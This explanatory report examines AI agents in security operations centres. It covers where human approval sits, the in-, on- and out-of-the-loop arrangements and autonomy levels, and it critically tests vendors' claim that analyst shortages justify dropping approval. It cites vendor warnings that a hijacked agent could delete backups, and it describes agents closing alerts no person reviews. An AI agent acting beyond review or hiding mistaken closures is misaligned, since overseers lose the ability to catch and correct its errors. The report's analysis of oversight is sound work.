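# Analyst shortages and the case for removing human approval in security operations

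## What is an approval step in a security operations centre?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the SOC as the "operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response". The team spends much of its day on alerts, which are automatic notices of possible attacks, and most turn out to be harmless. Since about 2025, some SOCs have given part of this work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that investigate alerts and can take actions through other software. An approval step is a point where a person must consent to an agent's proposed verdict or action before it takes effect.

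Companies that sell or run these agents often argue that analysts are too few and too expensive to review everything an agent does. How much a team would lose by dropping an approval step depends on what the person at that step decides, which in turn depends on where the step comes in the handling of an alert.

### From alert to closure

Suppose someone signs in to an administrator's account from a foreign address in the middle of the afternoon. Intrusion detection systems, which inspect network traffic, and endpoint software, which monitors individual laptops and servers, send their records to a central security information and event management (SIEM) system. The SIEM checks the records against a set of rules. The sign-in matches one of them, and an alert appears in the team's queue.

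These rules are deliberately broad because narrow ones miss attacks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, use the term "benign trigger" for the common case when a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation, which only local knowledge can show. The administrator in the example may be on holiday. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 1,022 were unrelated to the attack in the recording, and a single rule that fires on successful logins to a mail server produced 433 of them. Analysts who see hundreds of such alerts grow tired and careless, which is known as alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes it to the tension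 between broad rules and limited staff.

The next step is triage, the first investigation of an alert. SOCs usually sort analysts into tiers by experience, and triage falls to Tier 1, who are often junior. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the analyst considering the alert alongside reports on known attackers, the importance of the machine or account, and any known weaknesses in it. The analyst then judges the alert harmless, malicious or unclear. If the sign-in looks harmless, the analyst closes the alert, and the investigation normally ends there. Otherwise the analyst escalates it to Tier 2.

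Tier 2 analysts investigate in depth. They would look at what else the account did that afternoon and which machines it reached. In Microsoft's *Understand SecOps roles*, Tier 2 also coordinates containment, an action that stops a suspected attack, such as isolating a computer from the network or disabling an account. Once the attack has stopped, the responders remove whatever the attacker left behind, restore the affected systems, review what went wrong and close the case. Senior staff in Tier 3 spend most of their time hunting for attackers that the rules missed, and they join the response to serious incidents. Some schemes add a Tier 4 for management and policy. In a small organisation a few people may cover all of these roles, so "Tier 1" can refer to a task rather than a person.

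### Where an agent enters

Automation in the SOC is older than language models. For years teams have used playbooks, fixed sequences of steps that run whenever a certain kind of alert arrives. A playbook fails when an alert doesn't fit the conditions it was written for. An agent instead chooses each step based on what it has found so far. *Agentic SOC explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes the usual loop. The agent takes in the alert, adds context about the user and the machine, forms a hypothesis about what happened, and queries logs to test it. It revises the hypothesis and queries again until the findings stop changing. Then it gives a verdict with written reasons and proposes or takes an action. For the foreign sign-in, the hypothesis might be a stolen password, and a useful query would check whether the same account was active from the office an hour earlier.

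Research systems often divide this loop among several agents. In *CORTEX* (2025), one agent routes the alert to the relevant lines of inquiry, others query the organisation's tools, and a final agent combines the results into a verdict, an auditable report and proposed follow-ups. *CORTEX* escalates the whole alert if any line of inquiry warrants escalation.

Agents need not have the power to change anything. One prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) had read-only access and could only escalate or close an alert, giving a reason each time. It escalated an attempt to break into a critical web server through a flaw in Apache Struts, which is widely used web software, and closed an alert about an odd program signature that came from the organisation's own software-building system. It handled all six test alerts correctly, but they were synthetic and too few to show much.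 A read-only agent cannot disable an account or take a server offline, but if the team accepts its verdicts without review, it determines which alerts no person will look at.

### Closing an alert and containing an attack

A person at an approval step may therefore be deciding either whether to close an alert as harmless or whether to take a containment action.

Tsegai and colleagues point out that wrongly closing an alert can leave an attack undetected, because a closed alert may get no further review, whereas wrongly escalating one only wastes analyst time. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. In their test, five common agent designs each dismissed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. A sixth design, their own, requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts,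 compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five. These rates may not carry over to working SOCs, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors in one recorded scenario.

A wrong containment action disrupts the business. Isolating a server that takes customers' orders stops the orders, and disabling the wrong account locks an employee out. Panther, another security vendor, says approval matters most when an action "changes state, access, or availability", and that a named person should approve every action that isolates a server, disables an account or quarantines mail on a large scale. Delaying approval is also risky, because the suspected attack continues while the request waits.

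The two errors also differ in how quickly the team discovers them. An employee who is locked out by mistake will call the help desk within minutes, and the team can switch the account back on. Nobody calls about an alert that an agent closed by mistake, and an attacker has good reason to stay hidden. A team that removes approval from containment will therefore probably learn of its mistakes soon, but if it removes approval from closure, it may not learn of them until the damage is done, unless it rechecks closed alerts.

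A team can have one kind of approval without the other, as Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint shows. This product protects laptops and servers, and it had approval steps before language-model agents existed. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a customer can choose full automation, one of three forms of semi-automation, or no automation. Under the strictest form of semi-automation, every action on a suspect file waits for an analyst. Microsoft's *The Action center* explains that the analyst approves or rejects the waiting actions from a list, either one by one or several of the same type together. If nobody decides within seven days, the request lapses, with the same effect as a rejection. Under full automation, the software acts at once and the analyst can undo the action later. Microsoft recommends this setting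 and has made it the default for most new customers since August 2020.

These settings all apply to actions. According to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*, a verdict of "No threats found" leaves no action to take or approve under any of the full or semi-automatic settings. An analyst can look up the investigation afterwards, but the clearance does not depend on it. So even on the strictest semi-automatic setting, where the customer must approve every file removal, the software issues clearances without approval.

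Official advice on agents leans the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, quotes similar guidance issued in May 2026 by the Five Eyes governments (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It calls for approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as in system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. These examples are all actions, but wrongly closing an alert can do as much harm. Such a closure is hard to pick out in advance as a high-impact decision because the alert looks harmless when it is closed.

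### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where the person stands, and vendors and governments use them in roughly the same sense.

A person is **in the loop** when they must approve an agent's decision before it takes effect. For example, an agent finds malware on a critical server and prepares to isolate the server, but must wait for an analyst to confirm.

A person is **on the loop** when the agent acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene or reverse the action. An agent might delete phishing emails from employees' mailboxes as they arrive, while an analyst reviews the deletions every few hours and restores any mistakes. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency defines the phrase for government systems as meaning that the system runs autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed.

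A person is **out of the loop** when the agent acts and nobody routinely reviews its decisions. An agent that blocks traffic from addresses on a list of known attackers often works this way. Someone may still audit the agent occasionally, and *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026), from UnderDefense, a company that sells security monitoring, describes this arrangement as "audits only".

These terms fit single decisions better than whole teams or products. The Defender customer above is in the loop for removing files but out of the loop for clearing them, unless somebody reads through the clearances. The terms also describe the formal arrangement, which may differ from what people do. An analyst who approves actions without examining them, which critics call rubber-stamping, is formally in the loop but catches no mistakes. Similarly, a supervisor who never opens the log of completed actions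 is only formally on the loop.

### Five levels of autonomy

The most detailed scale for SOCs comes from *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025). According to Vectra AI, *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* published the paper in July 2026. Mohsin and colleagues adapted the scale from SAE J3016, the standard that grades the automation of cars, and gave each level a range of autonomy scores between 0 and 1. The last column of the table below applies the definitions above.

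| Level | Name in the framework | Example | Autonomy | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operations | Analysts read raw logs and isolate machines by hand | about 0 | No agent |
| 1 | AI-assisted operations | Software scores alerts and recommends actions; analysts decide | 0.2–0.4 | In the loop |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous operations | Software prepares the isolation of a critical server and waits for confirmation | 0.4–0.6 | In the loop for critical actions |
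| 3 | Conditionally autonomous operations | Agents delete phishing emails, block addresses and isolate computers; analysts review periodically or when an agent flags uncertainty | 0.7–0.8 | On the loop |
| 4 | Fully autonomous operations | Agents contain ransomware and start recovery; analysts audit from time to time | 0.9–1.0 | Out of the loop |

The framework's labels differ from this column in two places. Its full title for Level 3 includes "Human-in-the-Loop", although the description has analysts supervising on the loop. Mohsin and colleagues later group Levels 2 and 3 as "on the loop", although Level 2 waits for approval. A vendor that cites the framework and promises a human in the loop could therefore mean Level 3, where most actions take effect before anyone has seen them.

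A single level can also have different approval rules for closure and containment. In the framework's workflow for alerts, software at Levels 2 and 3 dismisses false positives automatically, while containment at Level 2 still needs an analyst's confirmation. The researchers tested an assistant called CyberAlly in simulated attacks on a port, where it operated mainly at Level 2. It archived the alerts it classed as benign and passed the suspicious ones to analysts for approval.

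Mohsin and colleagues also put the choice of level into a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, while λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Human involvement is H = 1 − A. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty. If both weights are 0.5 and a task scores 0.8 for both complexity and risk, trust of 0.5 gives autonomy of 0.6, the top of Level 2, and trust of 0.9 gives 0.92, which is Level 4. At full trust autonomy equals 1 however dangerous the task, so the formula does not cap autonomy for risky actions, even though the accompanying text reserves critical decisions for people. The formula also leaves out the cost of an analyst's time. In their discussion, though, Mohsin and colleagues allow more of the work to shift to the AI, under supervision,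 as analysts' workload rises, which justifies autonomy by staffing rather than by the system's reliability.

### From assistants to agents

In 2024, most language-model tools in SOCs were assistants. An analyst typed a question in plain language and received a summary of an alert or a ready-made search of the logs. Such a tool involves no approval step because it makes no decisions for anyone to approve.

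Vectra AI traces the earliest dated public use of the phrase "agentic SOC" to a cloud vendor's announcement in April 2025, which promised nine kinds of agent for tasks ranging from triage to malware analysis. In October 2025 the research firm Gartner formally distinguished "Cybersecurity AI Assistants", which only help a person, from "AI SOC Agents", which act autonomously, and warned that some vendors were selling assistants as agents. Products have lagged behind announcements. By August 2026 the cloud vendor's customer trial included one agent, for triage and investigation, with a limit of ten runs an hour. Gartner put the market penetration of AI SOC agents at 1% to 5% in June 2026. According to a vendor-commissioned survey that Vectra AI cites, most teams that use AI in the SOC still have a person review every verdict.

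John Hubbard teaches SOC analysts at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In *The Augmented Analyst*, he writes that agents can now direct their own use of tools and keep going until they reach a goal, while people remain essential for approving high-stakes actions and verifying important results. He expects analysts to become generalists who review and approve the output of several specialised agents at once. He writes that it is "yet to be seen" whether teams will then employ fewer analysts.

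## How does the argument from scarce analysts run, and who makes it?

Few of the companies that want less approval because analysts are scarce spell out every step. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Skilled analysts are scarce and expensive.
2. Reviewing an agent's verdict or action takes an analyst's time.
3. Alerts, and the agents that handle them, multiply faster than staff.
4. So people cannot review everything that agents do.
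5. So approval steps should go.

If the three premises hold, some decisions will go unreviewed. The conclusion that human approval should be removed altogether needs far more support, because a team that cannot review everything can still review some decisions, such as the isolation of an important server or a sample of closed alerts. Proponents of removal must also show that agents rarely make serious mistakes or that reviewers rarely catch them, and a shortage of analysts is not evidence of either.

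Strike48, which sells security agents, gives a hypothetical example in *Human-in-the-Loop Done Right* (2026). An agent receives 200 alerts, groups them into three cases, dismisses two as false positives and finds a phishing campaign in the third. A team that approves only containment would have one case to consider instead of 200 alerts.

### Statements at the RSA Conference in March 2026

On 23 March 2026, three executives questioned human approval on a panel at the RSA Conference, a large annual security event in San Francisco. Emma Smith, who heads security at the telecoms company Vodafone, wanted people to draw insights from AI and stop trying to review everything, "because it's just not going to scale" (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*). IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that she said a human in the loop is not the long-term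 solution, "certainly on scaled operations". That wording leaves room for human approval where there are few decisions to make.

Smith also observed that security teams rely most on automated controls, which they can prove over time, and least on controls that depend on human behaviour. That comparison applies better to fixed rules than to agents. Engineers at Elastic, a search and security software company that runs agents in its own SOC, warn that a language model can invent facts and reason differently from one run to the next, which a fixed database query does not do.

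Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's security chief, said the company has already taken people out of "some high-confidence use cases", where it has "100% certainty" that a threat pattern will cause harm. If the verdict really is certain, a reviewer has little to add, so this is the easiest kind of approval to give up. We can infer little from this example about ambiguous alerts, where an analyst's judgement matters most.

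Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer and president of its security products, based his argument on speed. He called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defence processes when the attacker uses agents. He said the time between a first break-in and the attacker's move to other machines had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds. In an interview that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he said people should write policies, set guardrails and monitor the agents.

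None of the three mentions a shortage of analysts in the remarks that Witts and IT Brew quote. Nor are they three independent voices, since all have business ties to Google Cloud:

- On the day of the panel deSouza (2026), in *RSAC ’26*, promoted Google's new security products, with the agentic SOC as their foundation.
- Vodafone is a partner. Google Cloud's *Vodafone and Google Deepen Strategic Partnership with Ten Year, Billion Dollar Deal* (2024) includes a plan for Vodafone to sell its business customers a security product that runs on Google's platform. Morris, in *Vodafone Business partners with Google Cloud for AI concierge and MDR services*, describes the resulting monitoring service for smaller firms, which was to start in Germany.
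- PayPal is a customer, and PayPal (2026) promoted its large data migration at a Google Cloud event a month after the panel.

Still, Smith and Khalfan also defend their own companies and would have to answer for a bad automated decision, so their views deserve more weight than a vendor's advertising.

Other Google managers made similar statements, and some went further. Godfrey (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, called for a move from "human in the loop to human over the loop". He predicted that by 2026 AI would "autonomously resolve or escalate" more than 90% of Tier 1 alerts. That figure includes both alerts that agents close and alerts they pass to an analyst, so it doesn't show how many alerts no person would see.

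Jon Ramsey, who runs Google Cloud Security, is planning for the possibility that SOCs must be fully autonomous within 18 to 24 months. When Witts (2026), in *Google Cloud*, asked him whether the hand-off to people would ever disappear, he said he didn't think so. He expects people to examine the cases the system has no confidence in, probably with many analysts on each one so that one person's error doesn't teach the system a wrong label. Each of those cases would take more staff time than a single approval, but there should be far fewer of them.

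Others at the conference disagreed. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, told IT Brew that many organisations are not mature enough to expand their staff, let alone to have AI control their security. David Boda, who heads security at the British building society Nationwide, said he wouldn't let an agent lead his defence today, though he considers it his job to make that possible later.

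Randall Degges of Snyk, another software security vendor, proposed a test in which a company logs every decision its AI makes and a person judges whether they would have made the same one. The company removes the person as agreement approaches 100%. This at least produces evidence of reliability, which the argument from scarcity lacks. But a single agreement score can mislead when most alerts are harmless. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, an agent that closed every alert would have agreed with a perfect reviewer 82% of the time and missed the attack.

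### Sellers who reason from the shortage

The shortage appears mostly in vendors' marketing. Proficio's *Agentic AI SOC* comes closest to stating the whole argument. Proficio is a managed security provider, meaning that it monitors security for many customers with a shared staff. It cites a global gap of about 4.8 million unfilled positions and an average of more than 10,000 alerts a day at large organisations, of which up to 40% go uninvestigated. It offers a system that acts "often without waiting for human approval". An optional feature contains attacks automatically, in under four minutes according to Proficio. But Proficio also says that AI cannot fully replace analysts and that its agents act "where safe and appropriate", without defining "safe" or "appropriate".

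The alert counts in these arguments vary widely. ManageEngine (2026), which sells IT management software, says a large company's SOC receives over 3,000 alerts a day on average, then cites a 2025 survey that found about 960. Neither company names the survey or dataset behind its figure. If the true number is nearer 1,000 than 10,000, the same staff could review a much larger share of the alerts.

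Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* also starts from the 4.8 million figure. It calls agents the "force multiplier" that security teams need and says they can triage alerts and block threats by themselves within seconds. It also warns that an attacker who takes over an agent gains an insider that could delete backups or steal a customer database. The company's main remedy is more software, including an "AI firewall" that blocks misuse as it happens. It describes people as "commanders" of the AI workforce but doesn't specify which decisions they would approve.

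Will Ledesma runs the monitoring service at N-able, which sells security and IT software. In *The SOC Is No Longer Human-First, And That Changes Everything*, Ledesma (2026) calls SOC teams "overwhelmed, understaffed" and describes AI as already making and executing decisions. He cites unnamed "recent reports" that AI automates up to 90% of investigation activity. The figure covers only investigation, and a team could automate all of that while a person still approved the outcome. He also notes that if attackers took control of the system that directs the agents, it could issue malicious commands at machine speed.

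Elastic's engineers write, "Hiring more analysts does not scale with alert volume." Their own SOC handles tens of thousands of alerts a month. Fixed queries first close alerts that match known harmless patterns, such as a source address that belongs to the company. An agent then examines the rest and gives each a verdict, marked as high or low confidence. The software closes high-confidence false positives without an analyst's approval. Specialised agents gather evidence on the other alerts, and a final agent reviews each case and can also trigger closure without a person. Analysts receive the remaining alerts with the investigation already written up.

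Elastic's team is the first user of the products the company sells, so its account is also an advertisement. It is still more informative than most because it specifically identifies closing alerts as the step that no longer requires human approval.

### Sellers who keep approval for consequential actions

Most sellers argue for fewer approvals, and few argue for removing them entirely. Strike48 complains that if every action needs approval, the bottleneck moves from "analyst doing the work" to "analyst approving the work", but it still requires approval for any containment action. ManageEngine writes that hiring enough people "isn't just expensive, it's impossible", yet it lists server isolation and user blocking among the actions that need human authorisation. That list is not fully consistent with its general description of an agentic SOC, in which the agent carries out "initial containment"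 without waiting for instructions.

*What Is an Agentic SOC?* from Rapid7, which sells security software and monitoring, likewise cites a shortage of experienced analysts and rising burnout. It still wants human approval for high-impact decisions and calls the risks of removing people entirely "unacceptable". *Human-in-the-Loop vs Human-on-the-Loop* from ReliaQuest, which sells a platform of security agents, is bolder. It calls approval "the wrong default for most of what a SOC handles" and says that it turns teams into "button-clickers". It lets agents take low-risk, easily reversed containment actions if the team already trusts the AI's accuracy, but severe or irreversible actions still wait for a person. Elastic's marketing is stricter than any of these. Its *What is an agentic security operations platform?* promises that "every action is approved before it executes".

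| Seller | What agents may do alone | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Strike48 | Investigate alerts and identify false positives | Every containment or repair action |
| ManageEngine | Triage, investigate and recommend | Isolating a server, blocking a user, carrying out repairs |
| Rapid7 | Repetitive tasks within set limits | "High-impact decisions", with no list |
| Elastic (product page) | Investigate, build the case and plan the response | Every action, or in another passage every "significant response" |
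| ReliaQuest | Also block known malicious addresses and quarantine confirmed phishing emails | Shutting down a live customer service, wiping a computer before investigators copy the evidence |
| Proficio | Also contain attacks, if the customer buys that feature | Whatever the system escalates |

The last column doesn't include closing alerts. Elastic promises human approval for every action, but its own SOC closes alerts without it, so Elastic evidently doesn't count closing an alert as an action. The sellers have mostly kept human approval for containment and dropped it for closing alerts, where mistakes stay hidden longer.

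Their wording obscures some of this. ReliaQuest uses "on the loop" in the usual sense, but Elastic's product page applies it to an analyst who approves each response before it happens, which most people would call "in the loop". Fernando Montenegro and Mitch Ashley, analysts at Futurum, a research firm that also advises technology companies, found in *RSAC 2026* (2026) that vendors at the conference used "human in the loop" mainly as reassurance, without specifying what people review, when, or at what volume.

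Vendors that promise to keep human approval have a commercial reason to do so, just as vendors that promise to remove it do. Buyers remain wary, and Kelly (2026) reports in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that trust in the technology is still lacking. Strike48 appeals to the same worry when it asks readers to imagine telling their board that an AI quarantined 200 machines at 2 AM over a false alarm.

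Some sellers treat human approval as a temporary stage. In Expert Insights' *AI & Cybersecurity*, Ric Smith of SentinelOne advises customers to keep a person in the loop until they trust the system. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, which monitors more than 60,000 customers, told PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity* that the first 90 to 180 days matter most for reviewing an agent's decisions. He wants a person to be able to review, interrupt or redirect any action that could harm essential systems. Dan Petrillo of the security company BlueVoyant goes further, arguing in Rowe's *AI in the SOC* that complete autonomy is the wrong goal, partly because automated systems struggle when logs go missing or a data feed breaks.

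In one case that ManageEngine describes, a shortage of analysts led a company to add a check before tickets closed and leave the decisions to analysts. Analysts at Transurban, a toll-road operator, were triaging only 8% of their tickets, and senior staff kept finding errors in closed tickets that nobody could reopen. Muhammad Ali Paracha, Transurban's head of cyber defence, considered hiring too expensive and too slow. His team built one agent to check how incoming tickets were categorised and another to check the notes before a ticket closed. Both agents passed their findings to an analyst, who made the decision. However, the team now plans to automate triage and response as a whole.

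### Four reasons that speakers blend

Speakers give four reasons for cutting back human approval: there are too few people to do it, it costs too much, there is too little time for it, and the work is too dull to do well. They often don't separate these reasons, but each supports a different remedy.

Proficio, Palo Alto Networks and Ledesma base their argument mainly on a shortage of analysts. If that were the only problem, a team could keep human approval wherever it had time to review, and could review more with more staff or fewer false alerts. The shortage affects closing alerts most, because harmless alerts vastly outnumber attacks. Smith and Elastic make the stronger claim that hiring could never keep pace with the volume of alerts. However, Elastic's own fixed queries reduce that volume before any agent or analyst sees it.

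Cost is a separate issue from scarcity, since a company might find analysts to hire and still not want to pay them. Proficio sells its service as a way to avoid the "multi-million-dollar annual cost" of an in-house SOC. Godfrey estimates that cutting triage from 30 minutes an alert to five could save $2.7 million a year, though he doesn't give the number of alerts or the salaries behind the figure. That saving comes from faster investigation, so a team could keep most of it and still spend a minute approving each result.

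The reason deSouza and Khalfan gave for removing human approval was lack of time, which hiring cannot fix because nobody can weigh the evidence and approve an action within 30 seconds. But speed matters for containment, while a harmless alert can stay open for an hour with little consequence. An argument that combines the analyst shortage with attack speed can therefore seem to justify removing approval for both containing attacks and closing alerts, even though the shortage mostly affects closing alerts and speed matters only for containment.

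Dull work can also lower the quality of review. Smith worried at the conference that people would get the "boring" task of checking off AI actions. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, told Witts (2026), in *Google Cloud's Anton Chuvakin*, about an app he had built whose results were right 85% of the time and very wrong otherwise. He tired of checking them within about a day. A colleague added that reviewing a task takes only slightly less mental energy than doing it. Chuvakin now recommends a human in the loop mainly for rare, critical tasks with an expert at hand. Without a check, however, the 15% of the app's results that were wrong would go through.

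Google's internal security teams automated some of this work, according to Chuvakin. They listed the decisions they would have handed to people and wrote down how a person would make each one, so that machines could follow the same steps. That works only where someone can describe the right decision in advance.

*Human "In" vs "On" the Loop*, by the security software vendor Fluency Security, describes a less deliberate way of removing human approval. It observes that many people who use AI coding agents welcome each approval request at first, then routinely approve the same kinds of action, and eventually switch the requests off. The company attributes this to growing confidence in the AI, but people who were tired of clicking would do the same.

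## Are security analysts in fact scarce?

The case for removing human approval starts from the claim that analysts are scarce. Proficio and Palo Alto Networks both cite a worldwide shortfall of 4.8 million cybersecurity workers. ISC2, a non-profit membership association that sells professional certifications, estimated that figure from a survey in the spring of 2024 and published no new estimate in its next annual study. The figure covers every kind of cybersecurity job, from auditors to software architects. It also measures how many more people organisations say they need, which can be far more than they are trying to hire.

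### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million

ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) draws on an online survey of 15,852 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces. It put the workforce gap at 4,763,963 people, 19.1% more than in 2023. An appendix gives the calculation:

workforce gap = (total demand − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

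Total demand is the number of cybersecurity jobs that organisations want to have over the next 12 months, and the entries and departures cover the same period. Suppose employers in one country want 100 security staff and have 60, and that 15 people will enter the field during the year while 5 leave. Employers are 40 people short now and will gain a net 10, so the gap is 30.

The result depends heavily on total demand, which comes largely from what respondents say their organisations need to be properly secure. Answering doesn't commit them to hiring anyone, and a manager who thinks the team is too small has good reason to say so, whether or not anyone has approved another post. ISC2 acknowledges that the gap is "not an estimate of current job openings", and that hiring freezes and layoffs don't affect it, because an organisation's need stays the same even if it has no money to hire.

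Under the published formula, a layoff could widen the gap. If a company wants ten analysts, employs six and dismisses one, its share of the gap grows from four to five, even though an experienced analyst is now available to hire.

The estimated shortage of security workers grew by almost a fifth in 2024, mostly because estimated demand rose. According to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*, ISC2's estimate of the workers needed worldwide rose from 9.5 million to 10.2 million in a year, while the number employed stalled at about 5.5 million. Yet in the same survey, 25% of respondents reported layoffs in their security departments and 37% reported budget cuts.

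The seven-digit total is also less precise than it looks. ISC2 estimates the United States first and uses the result as a baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable outside figures. The gap includes China and India, but the workforce estimate leaves them out for lack of data. *Security Management* compares the gap of 4.8 million with the workforce of 5.5 million, but the two figures cover different sets of countries, so the comparison makes the world look closer to half-staffed than the data can support.

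### ISC2 drops the figure and vendors keep it

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), which appears to be its latest annual workforce study, draws on a survey of 16,029 people, slightly more than the year before, but gives no estimate of the workforce gap. ISC2 explains in a research note that respondents in 2024 and 2025 ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people, so it chose to report more specific measures of skills and staffing. It doesn't call the old method flawed or withdraw the earlier estimates in the note, and it says that respondents still report shortages in their teams.

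In 2026 Proficio was still using the 4.8 million figure. Its page attributes the figure to "recent 2025–2026 data", although the survey dates from April and May 2024. The page also describes the 4.8 million as "unfilled positions", although ISC2 had written that they were not openings. A reader could easily conclude that employers around the world are advertising 4.8 million jobs that they cannot fill.

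Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at SANS, criticised the claim of a talent shortage at the RSA Conference in March 2026. In SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), he objects to the industry's talk of "millions of unfilled cybersecurity jobs" and argues that the larger problem is existing staff's lack of skills. Lee is right that the number misleads, but SANS benefits from his alternative explanation because it sells the training that would close a skills gap.

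### Three meanings of "shortage"

An employer that reports a shortage of analysts may mean that too few qualified people exist, that it lacks the money to hire them, or that its current staff lack particular skills. Which of these is true affects the case for removing human approval. If too few qualified people exist, one employer can hire more only by taking them from another, and automation may be the only quick way to handle more alerts. If money is the limit, the employer chose how many reviewers to have and could choose to have more. If the staff lack skills, they need training, and until they get it they may be unable to judge some of an agent's work.

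ISC2's 2025 survey contains evidence for all three, but money features heavily:

- 33% of respondents said their organisation lacks the budget to staff its team adequately.
- 29% said it cannot afford to hire people with the skills it needs.
- 36% reported cuts to the security budget and 24% reported layoffs in the past year.
- 34% said their staffing was about right, up from 30% in 2024, and 4% reported a surplus.

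ISC2 (2025), in its press release for the study, calls strained budgets "a key driver of staff shortages". The shortages were often mild. Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge* (2025) reports that 19% of respondents described a significant lack of staff, down two percentage points from a year earlier.

When ISC2 asked what caused skills gaps, 30% of respondents said they could not find people with the skills, 29% lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% could find the right people but could not afford them. These answers suggest that money is at least as common an obstacle as a lack of skilled candidates. The balance also shifts with the economy. The top cause in ISC2's 2023 study was an inability to find talent, and a year later it was budget.

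SANS and its certification arm, GIAC, surveyed 947 people, 72% of them security leaders and most of the rest in human resources. In SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), 60% said the greater challenge was a lack of skills in the current team, and 40% said it was being unable to hire enough people. The split a year earlier was 52% to 48%. Respondents had to choose one answer even if their team had both problems. Asked for the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, 36% named budget, 21% named time and 17% named a lack of qualified candidates.

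Both organisations profit if employers conclude that their staff need more training or another certificate. ISC2's respondents named AI as the skill their teams most needed, at 41%, and ISC2 is now developing an AI security certification, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026). The budget findings deserve somewhat more trust than the skills findings, because employers without money are less likely to buy courses.

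A lack of people is hard to separate from a lack of money, since few good candidates apply for a badly paid job. In the SANS survey, 46% of respondents named salary as a hiring challenge and 42% named unqualified candidates. ITPro's *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* (2026) reports on a survey by ISACA, another professional association, in which more than half of organisations struggled to retain security staff. Staff commonly resigned because of stress, poor pay and few chances of promotion. More than half of the European respondents expected no increase in their security budget over the next year.

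Vendors may still be right when they describe a security team as overstretched. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 47% of respondents often felt overwhelmed by their workload, and SANS found that understaffing and workload were the most common causes of rising stress. But the surveys cast doubt on the explanation that there is nobody to hire.

### What job advertisements show

Job vacancies are a better test of scarcity than the number of staff employers say they want, because someone has usually approved the money before a company advertises a job. CyberSeek, a project run by the US standards agency NIST with the labour-data firm Lightcast and the trade association CompTIA, compares the supply of US security workers with employers' demand for them. Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) gives supply as 69% of demand. CyberSeek (2025) gives 74%,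 so by this measure the shortage eased somewhat in two years.

Lightcast explains the 2023 ratio as 69 workers for every 100 job openings, but this doesn't fit its other numbers. Employers posted 663,434 jobs that year, and a 31% shortfall on those would be about 206,000 workers, less than half of the reported 466,000. The numbers fit if the ratio compares workers with all jobs, filled and unfilled. A shortfall of 466,000 is 31% of about 1.5 million jobs, which leaves about 1.04 million workers, fairly close to the 1.1 million then employed. On that reading, US employers lacked 31 of every 100 workers they wanted in 2023 and 26 in 2025. That is a real shortage, but much smaller than the 47 in every 100 that ISC2's worldwide figures imply.

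More recent counts point to weaker demand. The staffing firm CyberSN has tracked US job postings since 2023, with duplicates removed. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) gives these totals for the first nine months of each year:

| January to September | US cybersecurity postings |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 |
| 2024 | 244,911 |
| 2025 | 320,210 |
| 2026 | 235,786 |

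The 26.4% fall from 2025 to 2026 is measured against an unusually strong year. NIST's *New CyberSeek Updates Reveal 57,000 Increase in Cybersecurity Job Openings* (2025) described demand as speeding up, and Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) puts the drop from 2024 at only about 4%. CyberSN's researchers could not tell whether employers want fewer people or 2025 was an exception, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026). They noted that the three quarters of 2026 stayed within 1.5% of one another, as they would if demand had settled at a lower level.

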